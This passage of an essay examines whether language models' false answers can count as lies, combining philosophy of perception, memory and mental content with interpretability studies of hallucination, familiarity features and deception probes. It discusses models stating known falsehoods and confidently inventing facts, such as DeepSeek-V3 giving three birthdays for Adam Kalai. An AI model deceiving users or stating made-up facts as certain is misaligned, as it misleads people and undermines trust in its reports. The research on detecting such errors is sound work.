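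In the first row of the table, the model answers "Sydney" about one time in 20, from the same estimate and pressure that normally yield "Canberra". This random draw fits premise 1 best, and the argument's conclusion is correct here, since "Sydney" is a slip. But in the third row, the model answers "Canberra" 12% of the time, from the same numbers that usually yield "Sydney". The true and false answers differ only in the draw, so line 3 of the argument holds. Line 4 still doesn't follow, because the true answer also has an override behind it, like that of a liar who blurts out the truth. Even if every activation is the same, the shared process rules out a lie only if the true answer was sincere.

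This shows only that one process can produce several kinds of answer. The formula includes a truth estimate by design, and a real model might have nothing like it.

Smolin and Wilder did fit a formula of this shape to real models, however. They put 16 questions about each of 500 cases to every model, in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who the werewolf is, and how a social science experiment turned out. Three of the questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. For the decisions, their formula was

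$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes}) = a + b \cdot \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z)$ is the log-odds form of $z$, the model's inferred degree of belief in the case, and $a$ and $b$ depend only on the wording of the question. The toy formula is the special case in which $z$ is the degree of belief in Sydney, $b$ is 1 and $a$ is the pressure.

Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a generalised form of the AUROC. Weaker models did much worse. They also tended to need a higher degree of belief before acting when the question was worded as a bet, although the stakes were equivalent. In the formula, the wording changes $a$ but not $z$. As in the override, though more mildly, something other than the belief changes the answer. Because the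 method infers $z$ from behaviour, it doesn't show where in the network such a number might be, or whether any single state corresponds to it.

### The argument from hallucination

Philosophers of perception have argued for decades about a similar inference. Someone who sees a red ball and someone who hallucinates one may be unable to tell their experiences apart. Many philosophers conclude that both have the same kind of experience, a common factor, and differ only in whether there is a ball in front of them. Disjunctivists deny this and hold that a person who seems to see a ball is in one of two quite different conditions, either seeing it or merely seeming to. Most of them think that when someone really sees a ball, the ball itself is part of the experience.

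The best-known argument against disjunctivists comes from the philosopher Howard Robinson. In principle, a scientist could produce a hallucination that matches seeing a ball by activating the same brain processes when no ball was present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) states his general principle as "same proximate cause, same immediate effect". On this principle, if the brain processes are the same, the experiences are of the same kind. Disjunctivists reply that brain processes aren't enough for the kind of experience involved in seeing, because the ball has to be there too.

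Premise 2 closely resembles Robinson's principle, but the case for applying it is weaker in the same-mechanism argument. Robinson imagines the same brain processes in both people, whereas two answers from the same weights share much less. They are more like the experiences of two people who both have a visual cortex.

Even if the common-factor view were right, it wouldn't help the argument much. It would place the difference between seeing and hallucinating outside the mind, where most philosophers already place the difference between true and false belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people don't generally think of a belief's truth as one of its mental features. Someone can accept all this and still distinguish a mistaken witness from a lying one.

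Timothy Williamson rejects disjunctivism about appearances but raises a different difficulty for premise 2. He holds that knowing something is a mental state in its own right, and that nobody can be in it unless the thing is true. A person might know that Canberra is the capital, while a double with an identical brain believes it falsely because the double's country moved its government to Sydney overnight. On Williamson's view, the two differ mentally although nothing inside them differs. Critics who hold that the mind depends only on what is inside the head will reject this, but they need an argument other than the shared process.

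J. M. Hinton, who first set out the disjunctivist position in the 1960s, considered reports such as "I seem to see a flash of light". He thought this amounted to "either I see a flash of light or I'm having that illusion", which doesn't settle what kind of event took place. "The model predicted the next token" is similarly neutral. It is true of a recalled fact, a guess and an override, so it doesn't settle whether there is anything more specific to find out about each. Listing the cases separately doesn't show that they differ in kind either. Paul Snowdon, another early disjunctivist, pointed out that "2 or an odd prime" sounds like two kinds of number but just means "a prime".

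### Remembering and making things up

Human memory is a closer comparison, because a good deal of evidence suggests that accurate and mistaken memories come from the same process. The Philosophers' Magazine's *the bright side of memory errors* describes how people store traces of information and recombine them when they remember, sometimes mixing traces from different events. Schacter (2022), in *The seven sins of memory*, sorts memory errors into seven types, including misattribution and suggestibility, and argues that they reflect memory's constructive nature and its adaptive features.

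Kourken Michaelian, a philosopher of memory, goes further with his simulation theory, in which remembering is a way of imagining the past. *Is De Brigard a simulationist?* lists among its claims that memory and imagination don't differ in kind, and that remembering an event doesn't require the appropriate causal link to it. Felipe De Brigard, who defends a related theory, has written of accurate and inaccurate recall: "In both cases, however, the system is doing what it is supposed to do." Karpathy makes nearly the same point about language models in his remark about dream machines.

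The philosopher Sarah Robins objected that theories like these "collapse the processing distinction between memory errors and successful remembering". She wanted to distinguish at least two kinds of error. In one well-known experiment, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later remember "sleep", which wasn't on it. Robins calls this misremembering, in which people retain real information about the list but get a detail wrong. In confabulation, as she defines it, the person has retained nothing from the event they describe.

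Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, answers that a theory with one constructive process can still draw distinctions, and he calls De Brigard's remark rhetorical excess. His distinction depends on whether the process is working reliably, meaning that it tends to produce accurate memories under normal conditions. A person misremembers when the process is working reliably but gets something wrong, and confabulates when it is working unreliably, even if the resulting memory happens to be true. His example of confabulation is a patient with a severe head injury who said that he had won a running race the day before and that his prize was a piece of meat, put on his right knee. The patient had been a runner and had once hurt that knee in a race.

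Michaelian also distinguishes constructing a memory from monitoring it. In "lost in the mall" experiments, researchers get people to imagine a childhood event that never happened, and some of them later take it for a memory. They made the mistake when they later misjudged where the scene had come from, not when they imagined it, since they weren't trying to remember then. In *Confabulating as Unreliable Imagining* (2020), after partly conceding to a critic, he gave monitoring failures a larger role in his account of confabulation.

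The same process can produce both accurate and inaccurate memories and still go wrong in several distinct ways, and whether a memory is true is a poor guide to which failure occurred. This suggests looking for differences in reliability and checking in language models, even if the same loop writes every answer. None of the errors in this literature is a lie, because the person believes the memory. To lie about last night, a person must have a memory of it, accurate or not, and then say something that departs from that memory.

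### Would the argument clear people too?

Witnesses can lie even though one constructive process produces both their accurate and their inaccurate memories, and they rely on it whenever they testify about the past. If sharing a process ruled out a difference in mental state between a model's right and wrong answers, it would also rule one out between a witness's true and false statements, and no false testimony would be a lie. The shared process connects accurate memories with mistaken ones, but a perjurer may remember an event accurately and decide not to report what she remembers.

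A sceptic about machine minds has a good reply, which is that we know people have beliefs because we see signs of them apart from what they say. Someone who believes a bridge is unsafe takes another road, keeps the children off the bridge and worries when a friend is late. Signs like these let us say that a witness believed one thing and told the court another. A chatbot produces only text, so we have nothing independent to check its statements against, and the comparison with people fails.

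The reply keeps the conclusion but drops the original argument for it. It now rules out lying because independent signs of belief are absent, so the shared process is no longer relevant. It is also unclear whether those signs are absent. The decisions in Smolin and Wilder's experiment were also text, but about different things, such as whether to vote a player out or accept a bet at given odds. A formula fitted to two of the three areas still predicted the strongest models' decisions in the third. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. This looks more like a belief expressed in several places than a set of unrelated word associations.

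It is still much less than the person at the bridge has. The models answered questions one at a time, and their answers had no consequences for them. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every prediction and still deny that any of this is belief.

### Why a mistake needs the same machinery

A more surprising objection to the argument is that an answer may count as a mistake only if it comes from the same mechanism as right answers. The objection comes from attempts to explain how a physical state, in a brain or a machine, can be about something.

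Smoke in a forest can't falsely indicate fire, because if there was no fire, the smoke didn't indicate one. But a person can think that Colleen has measles when she doesn't, and a theory that explains thoughts by their causes has trouble explaining how such a thought can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses the example of a brain state that dogs cause, and that a fox also causes when the light is poor. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that the person looking at the fox has made a mistake. But if causes fix meaning, the state could equally mean "dog or fox", and then the person has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984, as the disjunction problem.

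The fox is mistaken for a dog only if it sets off the same state that dogs do. If foxes set off a different state, it might mean "fox" or nothing. Ruth Millikan makes the general point in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics* (1991), where she distinguishes representations that aren't true from things that aren't representations. A belief must have content before it can be false, and it gets that content from whatever makes similar beliefs true when things go well.

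Millikan and Fred Dretske both solve the problem by appeal to function. Dretske's favourite example is a bacterium harmed by oxygen. In the northern hemisphere, its tiny internal magnets point towards magnetic north, and so downwards, which steers it into deep water where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet over the water, the same magnets steer it up to the surface. The magnets work the same way in both cases, but the second result is an error because their function is to steer the bacterium away from oxygen.

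By this reasoning, the wrong answer "Sydney" would be harder to count as a mistake about Australia's capital if it came from a special falsehood module than if it came from the system that usually names capitals correctly. Someone who thinks language models represent things should therefore expect premise 1 to be true. But its truth isn't evidence that models represent anything, since a program that prints random words also uses one mechanism for all its output.

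The appeal to function applies less clearly to language models, because they did not evolve. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, which relaxes the evolutionary requirement. The paper also argues that what a state represents depends partly on how later parts of the system use it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) likewise argue that requirements about function are broadly compatible with representation in AI.

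We still have to specify the function, which raises Fodor's problem again. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, so a state that favours "Canberra" may have the function of indicating Australia's capital, or of indicating what people write after such a question. These are hard to distinguish because people usually write the correct answer. But where many people write something false, a model that repeats it has, on the second reading, correctly represented what people write. Post-training that rewards correct answers gives some support to the first reading, but philosophical argument alone can't settle which is right.

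### Lying, knowing better and intending to mislead

Line 4 of the argument rules out three things in one step: lying, knowing better and trying to mislead. They have different requirements, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

Knowing better requires the least. The speaker must have the right answer, and not by luck, when giving the wrong one. In the toy formula, this means $t$ is high for good reason. People often know better without lying. A tired teacher who means "Canberra" but says "Sydney" knows better, and so does an actor whose script names the wrong capital.

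A liar must also put the statement forward as true and, on the traditional definition, intend the hearer to believe it. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, looks for "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that a model believes to be false. It explicitly sets aside deceptive intent and statements that are true but misleading.

Those misleading truths show that someone can intend to mislead without saying anything false. A man who has eaten the last of the cake can truthfully tell his wife that he saw the dog in the kitchen. He says it to make her think the dog ate the cake, and he would have no reason to say it if she had watched him eat.

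The toy formula can't represent an intention to mislead, because it has no term for the hearer. A pressure of 5 might come from an instruction to lie, a user's hint or an accident of training that favours famous cities, and the formula yields 0.88 each time. It could represent such an intention only if the pressure depended on a prediction of what the user would come to believe, so that it disappeared when "Sydney" had no chance of fooling anyone. A model could constantly override its truth estimate without any such dependence on what the user would believe.

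### The argument repaired

The sceptic can do without the shared process altogether. A stronger version of the argument is about internal states:

1. Lying and knowing better both require an internal state that tracks whether a claim is true and affects what the speaker says.
2. Language models have no such state.
3. So language models neither lie nor know better.

This version is valid, and it also covers an intention to mislead whenever the plan is to get someone to believe a known falsehood. Whether the argument succeeds now depends on the second premise, which is a claim about how models work and could be wrong.

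Some critics argue along these lines. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) holds that a lie implies knowledge of the truth, and that strategic manipulation would require "at least an internal state", as well as a motivation and a model of the other person. It denies these to AI systems on the grounds that they output exactly what their architecture and data dictate. That isn't a good reason, because activations are internal states, and knowing that the architecture and data dictate them too doesn't tell us what they track. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) argues that a model's outputs can't be meaningfully separated because "there is no algorithm for truth". No programmer wrote such an algorithm, but no programmer wrote a board into the Othello model either, and according to *The MASK Benchmark* that model maintains an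 internal representation of the board.

Yetman's account of representation helps show how much someone must deny to hold the second premise. On this account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up when circumstances change a little, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it represents only the streets, because nobody uses the information about the ink to find their way. Information about truth in a model's activations might likewise be present but unused, in which case the sceptic would still be right.

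Yetman disagrees with philosophers who tie representation to success. Someone who always reads a map with its compass reversed will reliably get lost because of the map. Similarly, a liar uses an accurate estimate to arrive at a false statement. Someone who guesses on 20 true-or-false questions has about one chance in a million of getting them all wrong, so a person who does almost certainly knew the answers. The same test works on a model told to answer falsely. A wrong answer to the question about Australia's capital is much weaker evidence, since nearly any city picked at random would be wrong.

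If the repaired argument is right, there is no $t$ in the toy formula, only pressures such as how often people write "Canberra" after a question like this. Researchers could support the argument by showing that the best candidate for $t$ follows common opinion where common opinion is false, or that changing the candidate doesn't change any answers. If the candidate didn't follow common opinion in those cases, and changing it did change answers, the second premise would be refuted. Anyone calling a particular answer of "Sydney" a lie would still have to show that the candidate favoured Canberra at the time.

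## Do right and wrong answers arise in the same way inside a model?

A language model produces every answer with the same loop and the same weights, but the network could still do different things inside that loop when it is right and when it is wrong. To compare the two, researchers first need an account of how a model gets a fact right. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives one for two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J.

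### How a model recalls a fact

For each model, Geva and colleagues collected about 1,200 unfinished sentences that the model completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and Apple is the attribute the model has to find.

Besides its attention heads, each layer of the network contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The MLPs in the early layers build up information about the subject at the position of its last token. To see this information, the researchers applied the model's final scoring step to the activations at that position and looked at the highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". For the American football player Joe Montana, they included "NFL" and "quarterback". In the later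 layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject.

A position can draw only on the text up to that point, so in "Beats Music is owned by" the model assembles these associations without any information about the words that follow the name. The model makes its prediction at the last position, where information about the relation arrives first and information about the subject arrives in higher layers. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the attribute that fits the relation.

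The evidence for this order comes from blocking attention. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject in a run of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right word fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. Attention heads did the final extraction in about 70% of the predictions, so the account covers most cases of recall but not all.

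By this account, the network would gather associations at the word "Australia", perhaps including both Canberra and Sydney, and the upper layers would extract one that fits "capital". The network could give a wrong answer because the right association is missing, or because a wrong one is so strong that the upper layers extract it instead. Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their results don't show whether errors arise in the same way.

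### One association, two answers

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that some errors do. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in the text that models learn from. A model can use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of", where they count "Chicago" as correct. It can use the same association to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of", where "Chicago" is false, because he was born in Honolulu. (Obama actually taught law in Chicago and took his degrees elsewhere, so "taught" would have made a better example.)

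Cheang and colleagues contrast this with "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model with no information about her may still answer "Portland" because it is a plausible American city. They call the false answer about Obama an associated hallucination and the one about Johnston an unassociated hallucination. They hypothesize that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, and only weakly reflect whether the answer is true.

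Neither example appears in the test. The researchers built 12,293 prompts from Wikidata, a public database, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They ran the prompts through two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and always took the most probable token, so no error came from random sampling.

They then sorted the errors by how much each one depended on the person's name. For this they blocked attention to the name and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

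$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ before the block and $q_i$ is its probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if the block changes none of these probabilities. Suppose "Chicago" starts at 0.9 and one other city has the remaining 0.1. Lowering "Chicago" to 0.85 gives a divergence of about 0.003, and lowering it to 0.5 gives about 0.10. An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

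LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so 16% of its errors were associated. The figures for Mistral were similar.

Cheang and colleagues next tested how well various detectors could tell each kind of error from correct answers. They trained probes on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried two simpler signals, the probability of the answer and the number of visits to the person's Wikipedia page. These are the AUROC scores for LLaMA-3-8B:

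| Signal | Associated errors against correct answers | Unassociated errors against correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All the signals pick out unassociated errors well. On associated errors, the best probe reaches an AUROC of only 0.69, and the two simpler signals do no better than chance. Probability scores 0.49, which means the model is about as confident in an associated error as in a correct answer. Measuring the agreement among five sampled answers to each prompt gave an AUROC of 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

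Training the model to refuse produced a similar gap. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to one kind of error and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new prompts of that kind, but it also refused 29.5% of the test prompts it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind.

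### How much the labels build in

Part of this similarity comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated only if blocking attention to the name changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer, so attention to the name was bound to matter for both associated errors and correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer further tests that don't block attention. They corrupted the activations at the name and, separately, at the last position. The activations at both positions mattered about as much for associated errors as for correct answers, and much less for unassociated errors.

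The test at the name is not fully independent of the test that blocks attention. Information about the name reaches the last position through attention, so if blocking that path changes an answer a lot, corrupting the information at the name should too.

Other findings are harder to explain away. In the middle layers, activations at the name were about 5% smaller for unassociated errors than for correct answers, but about the same size for associated errors. At the last position in layer 25, unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while associated errors overlapped with correct answers. The silhouette coefficient, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly separate ones, was 0.40 for unassociated errors and 0.002 for associated ones.

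The results by popularity fit as well. For the least visited people, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most visited, 52% were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. A model has more to recall about famous people, so it has more chances to make associated errors.

The probes provide the most useful evidence for the same-mechanism argument. Sorting errors by attention prevents a probe from using how much the answer depends on the name, but leaves any other cues in place. If the activations also carried a clear mark of falsehood at the positions tested, a probe trained on 2,000 examples should have detected it. The best probe scored 0.69, which is clearly above chance but indicates a weak signal.

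The cut-off is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it. Some errors labelled "unassociated" therefore probably depend on the name as much as many correct answers do, and the 16% figure may understate how many errors involve recall.

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a clearer internal difference for common misconceptions, which one would expect to behave like associated errors. They grouped the internal features of Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, into 270 clusters and labelled each one by what it seems to do. They then compared true and false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Clusters that look up facts, such as one labelled "Celebrity Knowledge Retrieval", were more active for false answers, while clusters that seem to check facts were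 more active for true ones.

On plain factual questions from the NQ-Open dataset, by contrast, the retrieval clusters were still active when the model answered falsely, but they were less well coordinated. So if the labels are right, the model repeats a misconception because it recalls something and fails to check it, while an ordinary factual error comes from poor recall. Repeating a misconception resembles the monitoring failures in Michaelian's account of memory, where a person constructs a scene normally and then misjudges where it came from.

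However, a true answer to a TruthfulQA question often contradicts the question, and Sun and colleagues measured at least some of this activity while the model was writing its answer. A "fact-check" cluster might therefore just reflect the wording of a denial. Cheang and colleagues took their measurements before the answer began, so both results could be correct if the difference emerges only as the model writes. Sun and colleagues also made answers more accurate by directly changing the clusters' activity, which suggests that the clusters do more than reflect wording. A detector built on the clusters' patterns had an average AUROC of 0.68 in Gemma2-2B and 0.84 in a larger Gemma model.

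### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model could avoid the error about Brenda Johnston by declining to answer questions about unfamiliar names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found part of a mechanism for this in two Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once.

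The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four types, one direction was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The first is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the second on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

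The researchers then added each direction to the activations of a Gemma 2 2B chat model as it answered 100 questions about unknown names. The "unknown" direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100% and could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. The "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player whom the model had previously declined to discuss.

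These directions also affect recall. The attention heads that extract attributes normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction, the heads attended less to the name, even when it was known. If the model answers anyway, more of its answer must come from elsewhere, such as the kind of word that usually comes next in similar sentences. This supports the distinction between associated and unassociated errors without relying on Cheang and colleagues' labels.

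Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a direction that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones just before the model responds, excluding questions it refused to answer. The best one had an AUROC of 0.73 in an older Gemma chat model. It is also active on sentences like one reporting that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it seems to track whether something is unknown or undisclosed. Such a direction could detect a guess but miss a confident misconception, and the study didn't separate guesses from misconceptions.

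Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, has a more elaborate version of this mechanism. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and makes the model more likely to refuse. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress that group. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, these features suppress the "can't answer" group and the model answers "Basketball". For the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the model responds that it can't find a record of him. Artificially activating the "known answer" features makes it name a random sport for Batkin, such as chess.

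The same mechanism can produce a wrong answer when a name is familiar for other reasons. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku names a well-known image recognition paper that he didn't write. Some of the features for familiar names and known answers are active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they help prevent a refusal. Suppressing them makes Haiku refuse, but only when the suppression is much stronger than the features' normal activity, so they are probably only part of the explanation.

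In the Karpathy case, the internal state differs in familiarity from the one behind "Basketball". Nothing in that difference suggests that the model had the right paper available and named another.

### Errors that another prompt can fix

Models also make mistakes on questions that they can answer correctly under a different prompt. These mistakes are closer to cases of "knowing better" than a guess about Brenda Johnston is.

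Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, had three small models answer each of a large set of trivia questions six times. If a model was right every time, they counted the answer as known. If it was never right, they attributed its error to ignorance. They excluded questions it got right only some of the time. They then repeated the known questions with different text before them. One version asked for factual and precise answers. Another began with three wrong answers to other questions, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H.

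The models now got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong, and the version with wrong answers usually caused the most errors. Even the request for accuracy changed some answers. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but under that prompt it answered "Arctic fox".

Next, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text. This fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model and the setting, but never more than 3.2% of the errors from ignorance. They also trained a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors on known questions. It was right about 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. So the three look somewhat different inside the model, though a simple classifier often confuses them.

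Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found a similar gap with steering, which reduced errors on known questions by up to 22% and errors from ignorance by less than 8%. In the same study, models sometimes gave a wrong answer with high confidence even though they reliably gave the right one when prompted directly. The researchers call errors on known questions "dishonest" because the answer doesn't match the model's internal knowledge.

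That standard is much looser than the traditional definition of lying. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known example from psychology, in which people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's and would say so if asked who built it. Nobody would call them dishonest for missing the trick.

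Kim and colleagues name one kind of error after this effect. They call a confident wrong answer a "semantic illusion" if the model gets the question right under some other wording or setting that adds no information, and a "confabulation" if it never does. If the model never gets the question right but sometimes expresses uncertainty, they put the error in a separate category. Methods for correcting errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. The labels became fairly stable after about ten paraphrases.

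More attempts can change an error's classification from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on how many answers the model can't recall. An error can also be wrongly classed as a semantic illusion, because a single right answer among many attempts might be luck. For the typical semantic illusion in Kim and colleagues' data, a Gemma model answered correctly on only about one paraphrase in six, and a Llama model on only about one in eight.

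Larger models make proportionally more of their errors this way. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to the fact and having it supply the missing piece. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse. For example, a direct question might ask where Oasis played its first gig, while the reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

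GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since overtaken, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But without writing out reasoning first, they couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them. When models reasoned first, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

The gap between storage and recall is partly a matter of definition, because a model passed the storage test if it succeeded on either of two prompts but passed the recall test only if it succeeded on all four questions. But Calderon and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice versions, and the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones in that format. This suggests that the models had stored the reversed facts but had trouble producing them.

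Many of these failures happen at the start of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This fixed between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on answers of two or more tokens. In the Australian case, it would be like starting the answer with "Can" and seeing whether the model adds "berra".

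The opening "Can" is also a hint, since it rules out Sydney. To allow for this, the researchers compared correct openings with wrong ones that had the same answer type and a similar initial probability. The models continued the correct openings more confidently, which suggests they had some information about the right answer. But they rarely produced the right opening without help, because they gave a higher probability to a wrong one.

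Does a model that can be helped in this way know better when it gets the answer wrong? In the toy formula from earlier, the answer depends on a truth estimate $t$ and a pressure $p$ towards "Sydney". Here are two ways in which a new prompt could fix the error:

| What the new prompt does | Before | After | Probability of "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings the fact to mind | $t=-2$, $p=0$ | $t=3$, $p=0$ | Falls from 0.88 to 0.05 |
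| Removes the pressure | $t=3$, $p=5$ | $t=3$, $p=0$ | Falls from 0.88 to 0.05 |

In the first row, the model had the fact stored in its weights, but its estimate favoured Sydney when it answered. That is an honest mistake, like calling someone by the wrong name when you know the right one. The model answered against its own estimate only in the second row. A correct answer under another prompt is equally good evidence for both cases, so it can't show that the model knew better when it answered wrongly.

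### Which errors share the process?

Premise 1 of the same-mechanism argument holds best for associated errors. The network produces them through much the same internal pathway as correct answers and with about the same confidence, and probes barely distinguish the two. They differ in the question asked and in whether the association happens to be a true answer to it.

Premise 1 fails for unassociated errors at this level, although the loop and the weights are still the same. The network retrieves little information from the name, and its activations look clearly different from those behind a correct answer. Unassociated errors made up 84% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors in the test by Cheang and colleagues, though the share would be smaller for questions about famous people. Among errors that another prompt can fix, recall probably fails in some cases, while in others it may work but be overridden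 by something else in the prompt.

Unassociated errors arise differently from correct answers, but that doesn't support the charge that the model is lying. A model that answers "Portland" when asked for Brenda Johnston's birthplace has no correct answer to conceal. It is guessing, and whether it guesses or says it doesn't know depends partly on what its training rewarded. So for this large group of errors, the same-mechanism argument's conclusion is plausible, but its premise about the computation is false. None of these experiments gave a model a reason to mislead anyone, so they compare correct answers with mistakes and guesses, not with lies.

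Associated errors look the most like false beliefs. If someone thinks that Obama was born in Chicago, their mistake comes from the same memory that supplies the true things they say about him. They feel just as sure of it and will probably repeat it if asked again. Similarly, associated errors depend on what the model has learned about the person, are about as probable as correct answers, and are fairly stable when the model answers several times. They also come from the process that usually gets such things right, as when someone mistakes a fox for a dog.

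A belief should also affect answers to other questions. A model that believed Obama was born in Chicago should also say he was born in Illinois and deny that he was born in Hawaii. Cheang and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of fact, so we don't know whether their associated errors are consistent across questions in this way. If a model gave Chicago as his birthplace but Hawaii as the state, it would be using an association with his name without any settled belief about where he was born.

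## Are confident wrong answers guesses?

Two students who never learned the capital of Australia might write "Canberra" and "Sydney" in an exam, each because the name sounds Australian. They reached their answers in the same way, and the first was right by luck. Both guessed, which means that they lacked the information, had some sense of lacking it, and answered anyway. That is a description of their minds, so a mental description can apply to both right and wrong answers that come from the same process.

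Many of the wrong answers in the experiment by Cheang and colleagues look like guesses. LLaMA retrieved little about an unfamiliar person but still gave a father's name or a date of birth. Whether it guessed as the students did depends on how training leads to such answers and on whether the model registers that it lacks the information.

### Why training leads to made-up answers

Kalai and colleagues explain made-up answers without assuming anything about minds. They start from a task easier than writing, in which a program sorts statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements are valid ones from the training text, and half are random errors. Writing only valid statements is at least as hard as this sorting, because a program that never writes an error has to avoid everything a good sorter would reject.

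To make the comparison exact, they turn the language model itself into a sorter. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of errors. The sorter accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the pile that the sorter gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). The last term, $\delta$, compares the total rate at which the model writes statements above the threshold with the total rate at which those statements occur in the training distribution.

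The proof follows from the two ways a sorter can fail. If it accepts many errors, the model must write errors often, since it gives each of them a probability above the threshold. If it rejects many valid statements, the model gives too little probability to statements in the training text. Because probabilities sum to 1, the missing probability goes to other statements, and most of it goes to errors when they far outnumber valid statements. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half the pile.

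Suppose, for example, that the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, so the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is right and 364 are wrong. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects them all. It classifies every error correctly and every valid statement incorrectly, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The formula gives a minimum error rate of $1 - 1/364$, and the model's true error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

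DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and they look like draws from a spread of this kind. It stated each one as fact, so a confident tone is not evidence that a model gives its answer a high probability.

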